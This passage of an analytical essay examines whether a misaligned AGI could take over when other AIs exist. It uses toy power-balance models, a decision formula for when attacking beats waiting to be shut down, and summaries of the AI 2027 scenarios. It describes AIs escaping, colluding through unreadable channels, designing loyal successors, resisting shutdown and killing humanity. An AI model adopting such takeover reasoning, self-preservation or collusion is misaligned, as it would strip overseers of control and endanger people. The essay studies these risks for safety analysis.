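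Sabotage is therefore more likely to prevent or postpone a lone AGI than to produce one, at least among states that watch each other. The main exception is a leader whose AI can already hack well enough to disable rivals quickly and without being identified.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945. It was the only country with the weapon for four years and six weeks, until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949.

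The American nuclear monopoly ended in 1949 despite strict secrecy. A 1946 law stopped the United States from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. But the Soviet Union had capable physicists, and spies such as Klaus Fuchs, who had worked in the American project, gave them the design they copied for their first test. The Soviet government didn't announce the test, and the Americans found out a few days later when one of their aircraft picked up radioactive debris. The CIA had thought that mid-1953 was the most likely date, so the United States had badly overestimated how long its monopoly would last.

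The United States also proposed a merger of sorts in 1946. The Baruch Plan would have put dangerous nuclear activities everywhere under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected the terms, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place.

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who was usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander writes that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack it in 1947. Alexander considers the logic of attacking sound, though monstrous, because a country wins every conflict if it alone has nuclear weapons and is willing to use them.

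In practice, the monopoly gave the United States much less control than that. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, although it had no bomb. The United States moved bombers to Britain as a warning, but broke the blockade by flying in food and coal for almost a year. It was cautious partly because it had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, up from nine in mid-1946 and 13 in mid-1947, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by overrunning much of Western Europe. Americans were also tired of war, and a preventive strike would have killed huge numbers of civilians. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but again held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

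The case supports the objection in some ways. A four-year lead protected by secrecy wasn't enough for dominance, and the leads between AI companies in 2026 were a few months. AI companies also sell their technology to the public, which the bomb's makers never did. And the Soviet Union had no practical way to attack American bomb factories in 1945, whereas today's great powers could damage each other's data centres.

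But bombs differ from AGIs in ways that make the comparison less reassuring. A bomb couldn't help design a better bomb, and each new one required scarce uranium or plutonium. An AGI's developer could start many copies at once on chips it already had, so it might not face the shortage that limited the United States in 1947. An AGI might also take control without mass killing. Alexander suggests that a state could use superintelligence for bloodless regime change, and leaders who would never order a nuclear attack might find that tempting.

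The decision not to attack was also a human one. President Truman had seen what two bombs did to Japan, and he had to answer to voters and allies. A misaligned AGI in the same position might care about none of this, and would then hold back only if it expected to lose.

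## How does the balance of power change when the AGI has company?

An AGI that would hold back only if it expected to lose has to estimate how strong its opponents are. People who forecast AI risk have to make the same estimate, and they model it in several ways. Some ask whether one AI is capable enough to take over, some add up each side's resources, and some ask whether an AI would gain more by attacking than by trading. Adding other AIs changes the result in all of these models, though not always in people's favour.

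### Is one AI past the threshold?

In the simplest model, AI becomes more capable every year, and once a system passes a fixed threshold of capability, it can take over the world.

The level of capability an AI needs to succeed probably changes over time. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), an AI's success also depends on the opposition it meets. An AI that is good at hacking has to get past the defences of its own time, which people may be using other AI to build. An AI could also far outperform the best individual workers and still be weaker than the best organisations, which have many workers and the latest technology.

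So the threshold rises as AI spreads, but some of the same changes also lower it. Carlsmith expects automated factories, laboratories, vehicles and weapons to be easier for an AI to control than ones that need human workers. An AGI in 2021 would have needed people for nearly every physical task. In a world full of robots, it might only need to break into the software that runs them. It could also run copies of itself on many more computers, although it would be competing with other users for them.

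One critic of takeover scenarios argues from history. Wealth among individuals, power among nations and revenue among companies are very unequal, but a single party rarely holds more than 80% of the total. If AIs follow the same pattern, no one AI is likely to dominate. A reader replied that the critic should also consider power among biological species, where one species does dominate. Which comparison fits better depends on whether an AGI would be more like a new company or a new species, which is roughly the original dispute.

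### People with AI against AI

A person who plays chess against a computer normally gets no help from another computer. Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that this makes chess a poor model for a conflict with AI, because people in a real conflict would use every tool they had.

Barak and Edelman distinguish two kinds of AI. Short-term AI does work that someone can evaluate when it is finished, such as a piece of software or a design for a bridge. Long-term AI pursues a strategy over years, like the head of a company or a government. Only a long-term AI could plan to take over the world, and the people opposing it would have short-term AI to help them. They imagine two firms that both use AI engineers, one with a human chief executive and one with an AI in charge. Both firms benefit equally from the engineers, so the second is ahead only to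 the extent that an AI makes a better chief executive.

They expect that advantage to be small, because the distant future is too chaotic for anyone to predict well. Weather forecasters can use huge amounts of computation to beat simple averages for days or weeks ahead, but not for much longer. They also cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, heads of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and members of parliament about 0.7. If long-term strategy depended mainly on processing information quickly, we would expect leaders to score higher.

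In the same data, however, scores rise with company size, from 0.4 for heads of firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.6 for medium-sized firms and 0.85 for the largest. We would expect this if ability matters more when there is more to manage. The data also compare people only with other people, so they provide little evidence about an AI that could read every document in a company and discuss them with thousands of copies of itself. A commenter on the essay added that scientists often work on long-term plans too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton had outlined a way to prove the original Poincaré conjecture well before Grigori Perelman completed the proof.

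Parts of the argument are now out of date. In 2022, reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding it for good results, had achieved little outside games. Developers have since used it to train models that reason at length and agents that carry out long tasks. Anthropic says that Claude leads about a quarter of its AI research and development, so it is no longer obvious that Claude is a short-term tool.

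This matters because Barak and Edelman treat short-term AI as a tool that either side can use. Such a tool has no long-term goals that would lead it to favor the AGI over people, but an agent with long-term goals might choose to help the AGI. Their comparison of total resources is a clear improvement on a fixed threshold, but it also needs an estimate of how much of the other AI would actually work for people.

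### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented and serve only as an illustration. Suppose we can measure power in a single unit:

- The misaligned AGI, including all its copies, has power *A* = 150.
- Humanity without AI has power *H* = 100.
- All other AI together has power *S* = 200.
- The loyal share *q* is the fraction of *S* that would work for people in the conflict. The rest would work for the AGI.

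If the AGI is alone, it wins by 150 to 100. If it has company, the human side has *H* + *qS* and the AGI's side has *A* + (1 − *q*)*S*. Subtracting the second from the first gives the human side's margin:

margin = (*H* − *A*) + (2*q* − 1)*S*

| Loyal share | Human side | AGI's side | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 350 | −250 |
| 0.25 | 150 | 300 | −150 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 250 | −50 |
| 0.625 | 225 | 225 | 0 |
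| 0.75 | 250 | 200 | +50 |
| 1 | 300 | 150 | +150 |

When exactly half of the other AI is loyal (*q* = 0.5), the two halves cancel out and people lose by 50, as they would against a lone AGI. Other AI helps people only if *q* is above 0.5, and people win only if *q* is above 0.625.

The amount of other AI matters too. In general, people win if

*q* > ½ + (*A* − *H*) ÷ 2*S*

With *S* = 50, all of the other AI would have to be loyal for the human side to equal the AGI's power. With *S* = 1,000, the human side would win with a loyal share *q* just above 0.525. But more AI also increases the effect of disloyalty. If *q* is 0.4, raising *S* from 200 to 500 increases the human side's deficit from 90 to 150. The objection that an AGI would have company is correct that *S* will be large, but a large *S* makes the outcome depend even more on *q*.

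The example is too pessimistic in assuming that any AI that doesn't help people will help the AGI. Some AI might do neither, for instance because its owners switched it off when the trouble began. If 40% of the other AI is loyal, 10% is hostile and 50% stays out, the human side has 180 and the AGI's side has 170, so people win even though less than half of the other AI is loyal. In this example, people win if the loyal share exceeds the hostile share by more than 25 percentage points.

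### When attacking is easier than defending

So far, we have assumed that one unit of power is worth the same to both sides. The offence-defence balance is how much effort an attack takes compared with the effort needed to stop it. We can include it by multiplying the attacker's power by a factor *k*. With *k* = 2, an attacking AGI's power of 150 counts as 300, which equals the human side's 300 even if all the other AI is loyal.

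| Attacker's strength counts | Loyal share above which other AI helps people | Loyal share above which people win |
|---|---|---|
| once | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 1.5 times | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| twice | 0.67 | none (level at 1) |
| three times | 0.75 | none |

The middle column rises because a disloyal AI now adds more to the attack than a loyal one adds to the defence. If 60% of the other AI is loyal and attack strength counts double, people would be better off without any other AI. The result reverses if defence is easier. With *k* = ½, people would beat the lone AGI without help, and they would still win with other AI present as long as *q* was above 0.25.

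Several factors favor the attacker. An attacker needs only one weak point, so defenders have to protect them all. A misaligned AGI can also break the law and spread to any machine it can enter, while a loyal AI that finds an intruder on someone else's computers may need permission to act. But the loyal AI doesn't have to hide, and it can get help from police, governments and banks.

The balance of power differs between fields. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that secretly prepares a contagious and lethal virus. Friendly superintelligences might design a vaccine quickly, but people would still need months or years to test, manufacture and distribute it, and extra intelligence on the human side would do little to remove that delay. The attacker could release further viruses in the meantime.

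The most recent evidence comes from hacking. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The attackers used software that directs AI agents, together with either cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. The software was originally meant to help organisations test their own security. Attackers reportedly used one such program, Artex, against the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups had it. The agents searched more thoroughly and worked faster than human attackers, and they cost little to run.

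This is good evidence that the spread of AI also helps attackers. Open models help smaller companies and governments keep up with the leaders, which is part of the objection to a lone AGI, but criminals can download the same models. In the example, some of *S* belongs to people who use it against others. A misaligned AGI could pay them for help or use the same tools itself.

Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, explained in September why attackers were finding AI more useful than defenders were. An attacking agent gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because it has either broken in or it hasn't, while a defending agent often gets no clear signal that it has made a system safer. The defending agent also works on live systems, so a bad repair could shut down the business it was meant to protect. Someone therefore has to approve each action, as Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers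 much more than defenders* (2026).

Defenders have good reasons to wait for human approval, but it slows them down, and a misaligned AGI wouldn't need it. Small incidents without a human attacker have already happened. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details.

However, none of the weaknesses in these attacks was new, and standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen. The agents were also noisy enough for defenders to detect easily, although later versions may be quieter. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that AI was also helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the developers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, had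 patched more than a thousand in one month. Attackers' advantage may therefore shrink as organisations fix old weaknesses and automate more of their defence.

This evidence is harder to apply to an AGI. The NCSC gave no figure for the rise, and criminals with open models mostly look for known flaws. An AGI might find flaws nobody knows about, as the unreleased models of Anthropic and OpenAI did in cryptography. In December, the progress of the most advanced models led the NCSC to publish another warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

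### What a single number leaves out

Real power can't be measured in a single unit. Carlsmith lists many things an AI might need to gain control, including secrecy, hacking skill, computers, money, automated equipment, human helpers and political influence. An actor can't always exchange one for another. For example, an AGI with a million copies of itself but no robots or human helpers can't repair a broken power line.

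Adding everything up also hides gaps in the defence. Suppose the AGI can take over by winning in any one of three fields, such as hacking, biology and robotics. It can put all 150 units of its power into whichever field it likes. If people can't move their forces in time, they need at least 150 units in each field, or 450 altogether. They have only 300, even with a loyal share of 1 and no advantage for the attacker. Several imperfect layers of defence can work well together if an attacker has to get through all of them, but they protect much less if it can go around them.

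Surprise has a similar effect. The human side's 300 units include armies in their barracks and AIs busy with customer service. If fewer than half of these units are ready when the AGI attacks, the AGI is stronger in the first round and may be able to destroy much of the rest before anyone can organise them. But people can use surprise too, for example if a developer discovers the AGI's plan early and cuts the power before it acts. Some preparations are also hard to hide, since manufacturing weapons or robots takes buildings, materials and a lot of electricity.

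Where an AI runs and what it controls can matter more than how strong it is. A few employees may be able to stop an AGI that runs only in its developer's data centre, but the same AGI would be very difficult to remove if it had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world. A fairly weak AI that controls a country's weapons could be more dangerous than a much stronger one that answers tax questions.

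The two sides may also differ in how well they coordinate. The human side consists of governments and companies that distrust each other. If their disputes waste half of their 300 units, they only match the AGI. Copies of one model might agree more easily, since they have the same training and can exchange information very fast. But the critic who looked at historical distributions of power doubts that AIs will coordinate perfectly from the start. The critic expects their coordination to improve gradually, which would give people time to notice and respond, and adds that large groups usually become less efficient as they grow.

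Gradual improvement would help, but people don't always act on a problem they have noticed. Carlsmith compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but emissions are still a serious problem. AI adds another difficulty, because a more capable system can better predict which attempts people would detect. Fewer failed attempts could therefore mean that AIs have become safer, or just more careful.

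Despite these complications, the worked example correctly shows that extra AI can help either side and that a large amount of it makes loyalty more important. But we can't use it to predict who would win, because we have no way to measure *A*, *H* or *S* in advance.

### Would attacking pay?

An AGI that could win a war might still prefer to avoid one. The same critic argues that it could do better by working, trading and becoming rich under existing laws. War destroys resources that both sides could use, and the attacker might lose everything. If people are weak enough for the AGI to defeat easily, they also aren't much of a threat, so it has little to gain by attacking them. The critic put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next 50 years at about 10%.

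Readers raised several problems with this argument. The losses from a war may be tiny compared with what the AGI could gain by winning. An AGI that expects to use the energy of a star, for example, might not mind spending 50 years rebuilding after a war on Earth. People could also threaten the AGI by building another one with different goals. And laws protect property only as long as whoever has the weapons respects them.

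Even if war is wasteful, a deal that avoids it may not be very good for people. Suppose that the AGI and humanity are competing for resources worth 100, and that a war would cost each of them 5. An AGI with a 95% chance of winning expects 95 − 5 = 90 from a war, so it will reject any deal that gives it less. A deal can still leave both sides better off than fighting, but people keep at most 10. If the AGI's chance of winning is only 50%, it expects 45 from a war and might accept a deal that leaves people with as much as 55. Loyal AI can therefore get people a better deal without any fighting, by reducing the AGI's chance of winning a war.

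Bengio and colleagues argue that mutual assured destruction keeps the peace between nuclear powers only until one finds a reliable way to destroy the other. They also compare superintelligence to an invasive species, which tends to push out native species when it has large advantages over them. A deal with a misaligned AI might hold while the AI is weak and people are useful to it, but would probably last only until the AI was strong enough to take over.

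So bargaining requires comparable strength for as long as the deal is meant to last. Other AI systems could provide that strength, but only if they keep up with the AGI and remain willing to enforce the deal.

Denis Saklakov's *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* expresses an AGI's choice between peace and attack as a formula. The AGI receives one unit of reward for each period it runs. In each period, people shut it down with probability *p*. It can also take over at a one-time loss of *C*, after which nobody can shut it down. The discount factor *γ* measures the AGI's patience. With *γ* = 0.99, a reward in the next period is worth 99% as much as a reward now.

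If the AGI never attacks, its expected reward is 1 ÷ (1 − *γ*(1 − *p*)). If it attacks immediately, its reward is *γ* ÷ (1 − *γ*) − *C*. Attacking is therefore better if

*C* < *γ* ÷ (1 − *γ*) − 1 ÷ (1 − *γ*(1 − *p*))

With *γ* = 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per period, the right side is 99 − 50.25 = 48.75, so this AGI would give up almost 49 periods of reward to escape a seemingly small risk. A less patient AGI, with *γ* = 0.9 and a 10% risk, would give up only about 3.7. Saklakov treats *C* as extremely large for an aligned AGI, because harming people would itself be a terrible outcome for it.

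The formula leaves out most of what the critic and the critic's readers argued about. In the formula, the AGI earns the same reward before and after a takeover, so it can't get rich through trade or gain resources by conquest. Its only reason to attack is the risk of shutdown. If that risk is zero, the right side of the formula is −1, and attacking is never worthwhile, even if the attack itself involves no loss. This fits the critic's proposal to give AIs legal rights so that they have less reason to revolt, although an AGI that wanted more resources could still have a reason to attack.

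Saklakov also assumes that a takeover always succeeds. We can relax this by adding a probability of success *s* and supposing that a failed attack leaves the AGI with nothing. It then attacks if

*s* × *γ* ÷ (1 − *γ*) − *C* > 1 ÷ (1 − *γ*(1 − *p*))

With *γ* = 0.99, *p* = 0.01 and *C* = 1, the AGI needs about a 52% chance of success. Loyal AI that lowers the AGI's chances below that level would deter it.

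But having company may also increase *p*. A developer with many good models can easily shut one down and use another, and it probably replaces its models often. If the risk of shutdown is 10% per period instead of 1%, the AGI has much less to lose, and it attacks if its chance of success is above about 10%. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that a self-preserving AI that expects a new version to replace it may act even if it isn't sure that its plan will work. Other AIs could therefore make attempts more common but less likely to succeed. Failed attempts would at least warn people about the problem, if they weren't catastrophic themselves.

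If there are two misaligned AGIs, one might also attack people first to get ahead of the other. Saklakov raises this possibility but doesn't model it, so we can't use the formula to estimate how likely it is.

### Losing to many AIs

In all these models, people face a single AGI, but they could also lose control of the world to several. Carlsmith defines the catastrophe as nearly all humans permanently losing power, whether to one AI or to many. Chimpanzees have no say in what happens to them, even though no single human rules the world. In the same way, people might gradually become irrelevant while AIs of similar strength compete and cooperate with each other. Carlsmith thinks the human position would be precarious if nearly all of the most capable AIs sought power in ways people didn't intend and also controlled most science, technology and economic growth.

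The AIs could cause a disaster without a common plan, because many smaller, separate failures could add up to one. More developers also means more chances for something to go wrong, whereas a world with only one AGI project can have at most one misaligned project. If each project had a 2% chance of producing an AGI that tried to seize power, and the chances were independent, there would be about a 10% chance of at least one such AGI among five projects and about a 33% chance among 20. In reality the chances aren't independent, because developers use similar methods. Each attempt to seize power would also meet more opposition in a world with 20 projects.

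Defeating a misaligned AGI would also not necessarily keep people in charge. Suppose that in the worked example, 50 units of the other AI are loyal to people and the remaining 150 belong to AIs that oppose the AGI for their own reasons. Together with humanity's 100, they outmatch the AGI by 300 to 150. After the victory, people and their loyal AI have 150 units, the same as their former allies.

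## Would other AIs side with people?

A misaligned AGI would be far less dangerous if most other AIs sided with people against it. The most detailed public debate about whether they would began in 2025 with a scenario in which almost none do.

### A takeover with several AIs

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, describes month by month how automated AI research might lead to human extinction. By June 2027 the leading developer, a fictional American company called OpenBrain, runs 250,000 copies of its model Agent-3 and makes about a year's progress in algorithms every month. In September it runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which think about 50 times as fast as people.

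Agent-4 is misaligned because its training rewarded it much more for succeeding at difficult tasks than for being honest. It wants to continue its research and gain influence, and it cares about people roughly as much as most people care about insects. OpenBrain's safety researchers notice warning signs, but a committee of managers and officials votes 6–4 to keep using the model, partly because the Chinese company DeepCent is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. Officials come to trust Agent-5 and give it more and more control over the economy and the armed forces. In mid-2030, biological weapons kill almost everyone and drones hunt down the survivors.

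*AI 2027* describes a world with several advanced AIs. In August 2027, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI computing power, DeepCent has 10%, and the other American companies, which are roughly six months behind, have about 50%. By early 2028, DeepCent's AI is slightly superhuman, and it recognises what OpenBrain's Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. But it is misaligned too, and it agrees to support Agent-5 against people although the two have different goals. They carry out their bargain by designing a new AI together. People lose in this story because the share of AI loyal to them is close to zero, not because they face a lone AGI.

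*AI 2027* also has a happier ending, in which OpenBrain goes back to a weaker model. The United States merges its leading projects and builds a superintelligence whose reasoning people can follow and which stays loyal to its overseers. China's AI is misaligned in this ending too, but it is weaker than the American one, so it cooperates in return for some resources in deep space. In both endings, the Chinese AI makes a deal with whoever has the stronger AI.

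### Buterin's objection

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticised the scenario in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) for giving the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay about the same. He expects AI to develop more slowly, but accepted the scenario's pace for the sake of argument. The scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, so doctors and engineers in that world should have far better tools than today's. Buterin argued that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

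Those filters were part of Buterin's answer to the biological attack. He estimated that cleaner air might cut the spread of airborne diseases fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would give an 18-fold reduction. He thought a reduction of 10 to 20 times would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles.

The margin is thinner than he suggested. By the usual estimate, one person with measles infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. Cutting transmission 18-fold brings that down to one or less, but cutting it tenfold still lets the disease spread. An AI might also design something more contagious than measles.

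Buterin expects defenders to have the advantage over hackers in the long run, because a developer with a superhuman bug-finder can fix every serious flaw before releasing a program. The rise in AI-assisted attacks in late 2026 suggests that defenders didn't have this advantage yet. To counter manipulation, he wants people to have AI advisers that are loyal to them and nearly as capable as the manipulator. If there isn't time to equip everyone, he thinks politicians, civil servants and programmers in important positions should come first.

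He named three conditions for this to work. The misaligned AI must not control everyone's police and armies, be able to disable everyone's defences at once by hacking, or control public debate so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves. Even then, he expected a war with such an AI to be extremely dangerous. But an AI that already has a comfortable position might not risk an attack that would probably fail in part.

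Buterin concluded that helping one well-meaning project win the race could be a mistake, because nobody else would be strong enough to resist if its AI turned out to be misaligned.

### Who would build the defences?

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted the essay and answered it point by point. He agreed that a rival company with a friendly superintelligence could foil any particular plan of attack, and that longer timelines would leave more room for defence. But he gave three reasons why he didn't expect such a rival to exist when people needed it.

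- **Consolidation.** He imagined that the leading companies would absorb, partner with or crush their competitors during 2028. The world would still get its cures for cancer and ageing, but nearly all of them would come from the misaligned AIs of OpenBrain and DeepCent.
- **The lead.** At the scenario's pace of progress, he thought a friendly AI that was six months behind would probably lose. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader throughout the intelligence explosion.
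- **Alignment.** At least one of those companies would also need an AI it could trust. Kokotajlo expected the extra work on alignment to cost a company more than three months.

According to public information from 2026, the top American companies were within three months of each other, so they met his condition about the lead, at least before any intelligence explosion. The extra work of making an AI trustworthy could change that. A company that starts two months behind and spends four more months on this work ends up six months behind.

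Kokotajlo also distinguished surviving an attack from winning a war. France might have a power grid that no superintelligence could hack, but it would still face an army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies.

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, added that AIs would have to build the defences. If all the best AIs belonged to one coalition, they could fail to build any that would stop them, or build bad ones.

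Tom Davidson thought people might notice. OpenBrain could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects, ask human experts for their own 50, and become suspicious if the AI had missed a great idea. Kokotajlo doubted that this would settle anything. He argued that outside experts could easily list ten reforms that would make OpenAI more accountable, and OpenAI might not be carrying out any of them, but most people don't take this as proof of bad intentions. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, replied that a whole company has much more leverage over its AI than a few nonprofits have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed that this was true of a company in which everyone distrusts the AI. He had been imagining one whose leaders trust it and only a few junior employees are worried, so they largely disagreed about who in the company would distrust the AI.

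Davidson also disputed that a six-month lead would be decisive. An AI needs factories, robots and weapons to take over by force, and building them takes years even with superhuman engineers. A friendly AI that arrives six months late would still have most of that time to prepare. The scenario's dates support him. OpenBrain has superintelligence by December 2027, and the attack comes in mid-2030, about 30 months later. A rival six months behind would have about 24 months to install filters and build defensive weapons.

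Those 24 months are useful only if the rival can still act independently. If OpenBrain has bought the rival or taken its computers by the middle of 2028, the friendly AI may never build anything. Davidson saw this as a reason not to combine all AGI work in one project, since a single company that solved alignment could then protect everyone else. A slow build-up of factories makes a short lead less dangerous, but it also makes keeping competitors separate more important.

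A longer warning also doesn't guarantee that people will use it. Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why, if defensive AI is supposed to stay ahead, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots were encouraging in some users. The harm occurred before anyone built such a defense, although the technology to try it existed.

### Would the AIs combine?

Holden Karnofsky discussed the idea of a balance of power in the same 2022 essay in which he estimated how many copies a developer could run. He thought such a balance was a reasonable answer to many frightening stories about new weapons, but argued that it fails if AIs have different goals from people and are willing to work together against them. The outcome then depends on how strong all the AIs are compared with all the people, however evenly companies and governments divide the AIs between them.

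Karnofsky assumed this cooperation in order to ask whether the AIs could win. His essay therefore shows what would follow from an alliance of AIs, but gives little reason to expect one.

The critic of takeover scenarios who compared AIs with companies and nations gave several reasons to doubt that AIs would unite against people. Competing developers train their models separately, and even models that start from the same training run differ after developers adapt them to different jobs. Two AIs with different goals also can't yet merge into one agent that pursues a compromise between them. A reader pointed out that developers do combine the weights of two models, but the critic didn't mean that kind of merging. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 and the Chinese AI merge their goals by building a joint successor, but by then they are already far better than people at designing AI.

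The critic expected people to hand over control well before then, when AIs were only somewhat better than people at coordinating. Smarter successors would have to deal with anything that went wrong later. One reader asked how anyone could know they would find a solution, since by then it might be too late to keep people in charge.

#### Copies of one model

The critic saw no strong argument that all the copies of a model would automatically unite, though it seems natural to treat them as one agent. The copies might have indexical preferences, preferences that refer to whoever holds them. Identical twins who each want the last seat on a plane have the same character, but they want different things, because each wants the seat for himself. Two copies of an AI that each want to keep running are in the same position if there is only enough hardware for one.

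Other goals don't divide copies this way. If both copies want the world to contain as many solar panels as possible, it makes no difference to either which one builds them. So whether copies act as one agent depends on what they want as well as how similar they are.

In *AI 2027*, a single copy of Agent-4 doesn't mind being shut down, because this happens all the time in ordinary research. But the collective of copies tries to preserve itself and gain influence, as companies do, and OpenBrain's employees start to use the name "Agent-4" for the whole group. This picture is coherent, but *AI 2027* presents it as a guess about AI psychology.

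#### Models from different companies

Demski doubted that even hundreds of leading companies would give people much protection, because they would all train their AIs with similar methods and data. Some companies also train their models on a rival model's answers, which could pass on that model's faults.

The chance that at least one AGI would side with people depends heavily on whether developers use the same alignment method. Suppose that five developers each have a 20% chance of producing a misaligned AGI. If the chances are independent, the probability that all five do so, leaving people with no loyal AGI, is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If all five use one method that either works for everyone or for no one, the probability is 20%, the same as with a single AGI. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, but nobody knows where.

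Misaligned AIs with different goals may still all want more freedom from human control, just as rival smugglers all prefer a weak coastguard. The critic accepted that AIs might unite over shared grievances, which was one reason for the proposal to give them legal rights.

One reader argued that misaligned AIs might have to act quickly, because any advantage they have is likely to be temporary if people can use powerful AI to make rapid progress on alignment. The critic answered that this argument assumes a united group of misaligned AIs on one side and people with loyal AIs on the other. He expected a much messier world of competing people, companies and AIs. Both may be right about different periods, because a temporary advantage gives separate AIs a reason to unite.

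A plot among many AIs also requires communication, which Alexander considers pivotal in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. In the ending where people die, AIs exchange their internal signals directly, which is faster and richer than English but unreadable to anyone else. In the ending where people survive, companies accept slower AI and make it communicate in English, and weaker models check the messages. The AIs never organise a successful plot, and they invent better alignment methods under supervision. If this is correct, developers can influence how well AIs coordinate.

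### Deals with people and deals with each other

Finnveden thought that several misaligned superintelligences, with no loyal one to oppose them, would probably agree to overthrow humanity and split the gains. Another reader suggested that if three AIs would share everything equally, people could offer one of them 80% to help defeat the other two.

A large enough reward might tempt an AI to side with people. To use invented numbers, suppose three AIs are planning a takeover with a 50% chance of success, and each would get a third of everything if it worked and nothing if it failed. Each expects 0.5 × ⅓, or about 17%. If one AI reveals the plot, the takeover fails, and that AI believes there is a 90% chance that people will give it the reward they promised. To match what it expects from the takeover, people must offer it at least 17% ÷ 0.9, or about 19% of everything.

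| Number of AIs in the plot | Chance that the takeover works | Reward needed to make one change sides |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 33% |
| 3 | 50% | 19% |
| 10 | 50% | 6% |

A larger conspiracy is easier to break because each member expects a smaller share. The necessary reward also falls if additional resources matter less to the AI the more it has. If four times the resources are worth only twice as much to it, the 19% in the second row drops to about 10%. But the necessary reward rises if the AI doubts the promise. If it expects a 30% chance of receiving the reward instead of 90%, the 19% rises to about 56%.

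Davidson thought people could make more credible promises than AIs planning a takeover, because people can use courts and contracts that they already intend to uphold. Those AIs would be preparing to break the law and lie, so they would have less reason to trust each other. He argued that revolutionary movements often turn on themselves for the same reason, and that countries that have had one coup tend to have more. If even one group of AIs came forward, it could expose all the others.

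Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, didn't believe that ordinary people could make a real deal with a superintelligence, because they couldn't check whether it was keeping its side of the deal or force it to. If they asked it for tools to check, it could give them tools with hidden flaws.

Finnveden's doubts were more about whether people would try. He thought there was a less than 50% chance that people would make a credible offer of a large share of future resources, even if it would prevent a takeover. An individual might promise an AI money, but securing legal rights or hard power for it would probably require a government. AIs dealing with each other wouldn't have to rely on promises if they could arrange to be similarly strong after a takeover. Once AIs were capable enough, people might be unable to tell which ones were misaligned, or which proposals would leave people in charge.

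Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually be competent enough to pursue useful deals, whereas people might not be. But he thought that a few people could make a credible offer without everyone's agreement, and that an AI that knew of a plot might have evidence anyone could understand. The exchange suggests that deals could break up a conspiracy while people can still check the evidence and enforce the terms. Deals are therefore most useful early, and it would help if governments worked out in advance what they could offer.

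#### A closer race

In the AI Futures Project's 2026 follow-up, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, two American competitors start only one month behind OpenBrain. One of them, Elaris Labs, builds a trustworthy AI called Elara-3. The scenario's main writer, Steven, says he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team.

Agent-4 and the Chinese AI are both misaligned, and they join forces because each would probably lose to the United States alone. Each would betray the other if it could seize power by itself, but neither is ever strong enough. Agent-4 escapes and offers to work for governments that fear American domination, and over a dozen accept. This puts people on both sides of the conflict, because some governments knowingly rely on an AI that others consider dangerous.

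The two misaligned AIs estimate that they have a 10% chance of taking over the world. They negotiate with Elara-3 instead, and the three agree that the Chinese AI will get 50% of space, Agent-4 will get 25%, and Elara-3 will look after the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies. People keep the Earth. To enforce the agreement, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power for several months, until they have new chips that will run only a jointly designed AI.

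The weaker side gets three quarters of everything, which is odd because two AIs that expect a 10% chance of winning a war should accept much less. The explanation given is that Elara-3 wants to avoid mass death and would rather have a small share for certain than risk losing everything, while its opponents are willing to gamble. This may be a real weakness of loyal AIs in negotiations. An AI that cares about people has more to lose from a war, so an AI that doesn't care can extort more from it.

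Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, has suggested that AIs and people could restrain a rogue AI together. In the follow-up scenario, loyal AIs have the advantage that their claims of loyalty are true, and people who believe them can give them computers and legal authority. This support allows Elara-3 to overtake two AIs that were ahead of it. Misaligned AIs can use whichever kind of attack is hardest to stop, without needing anyone's permission. Joint restraint therefore seems most promising if people identify the loyal AIs early and give them clear authority to act.

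### Cheating, carelessness and shared faults

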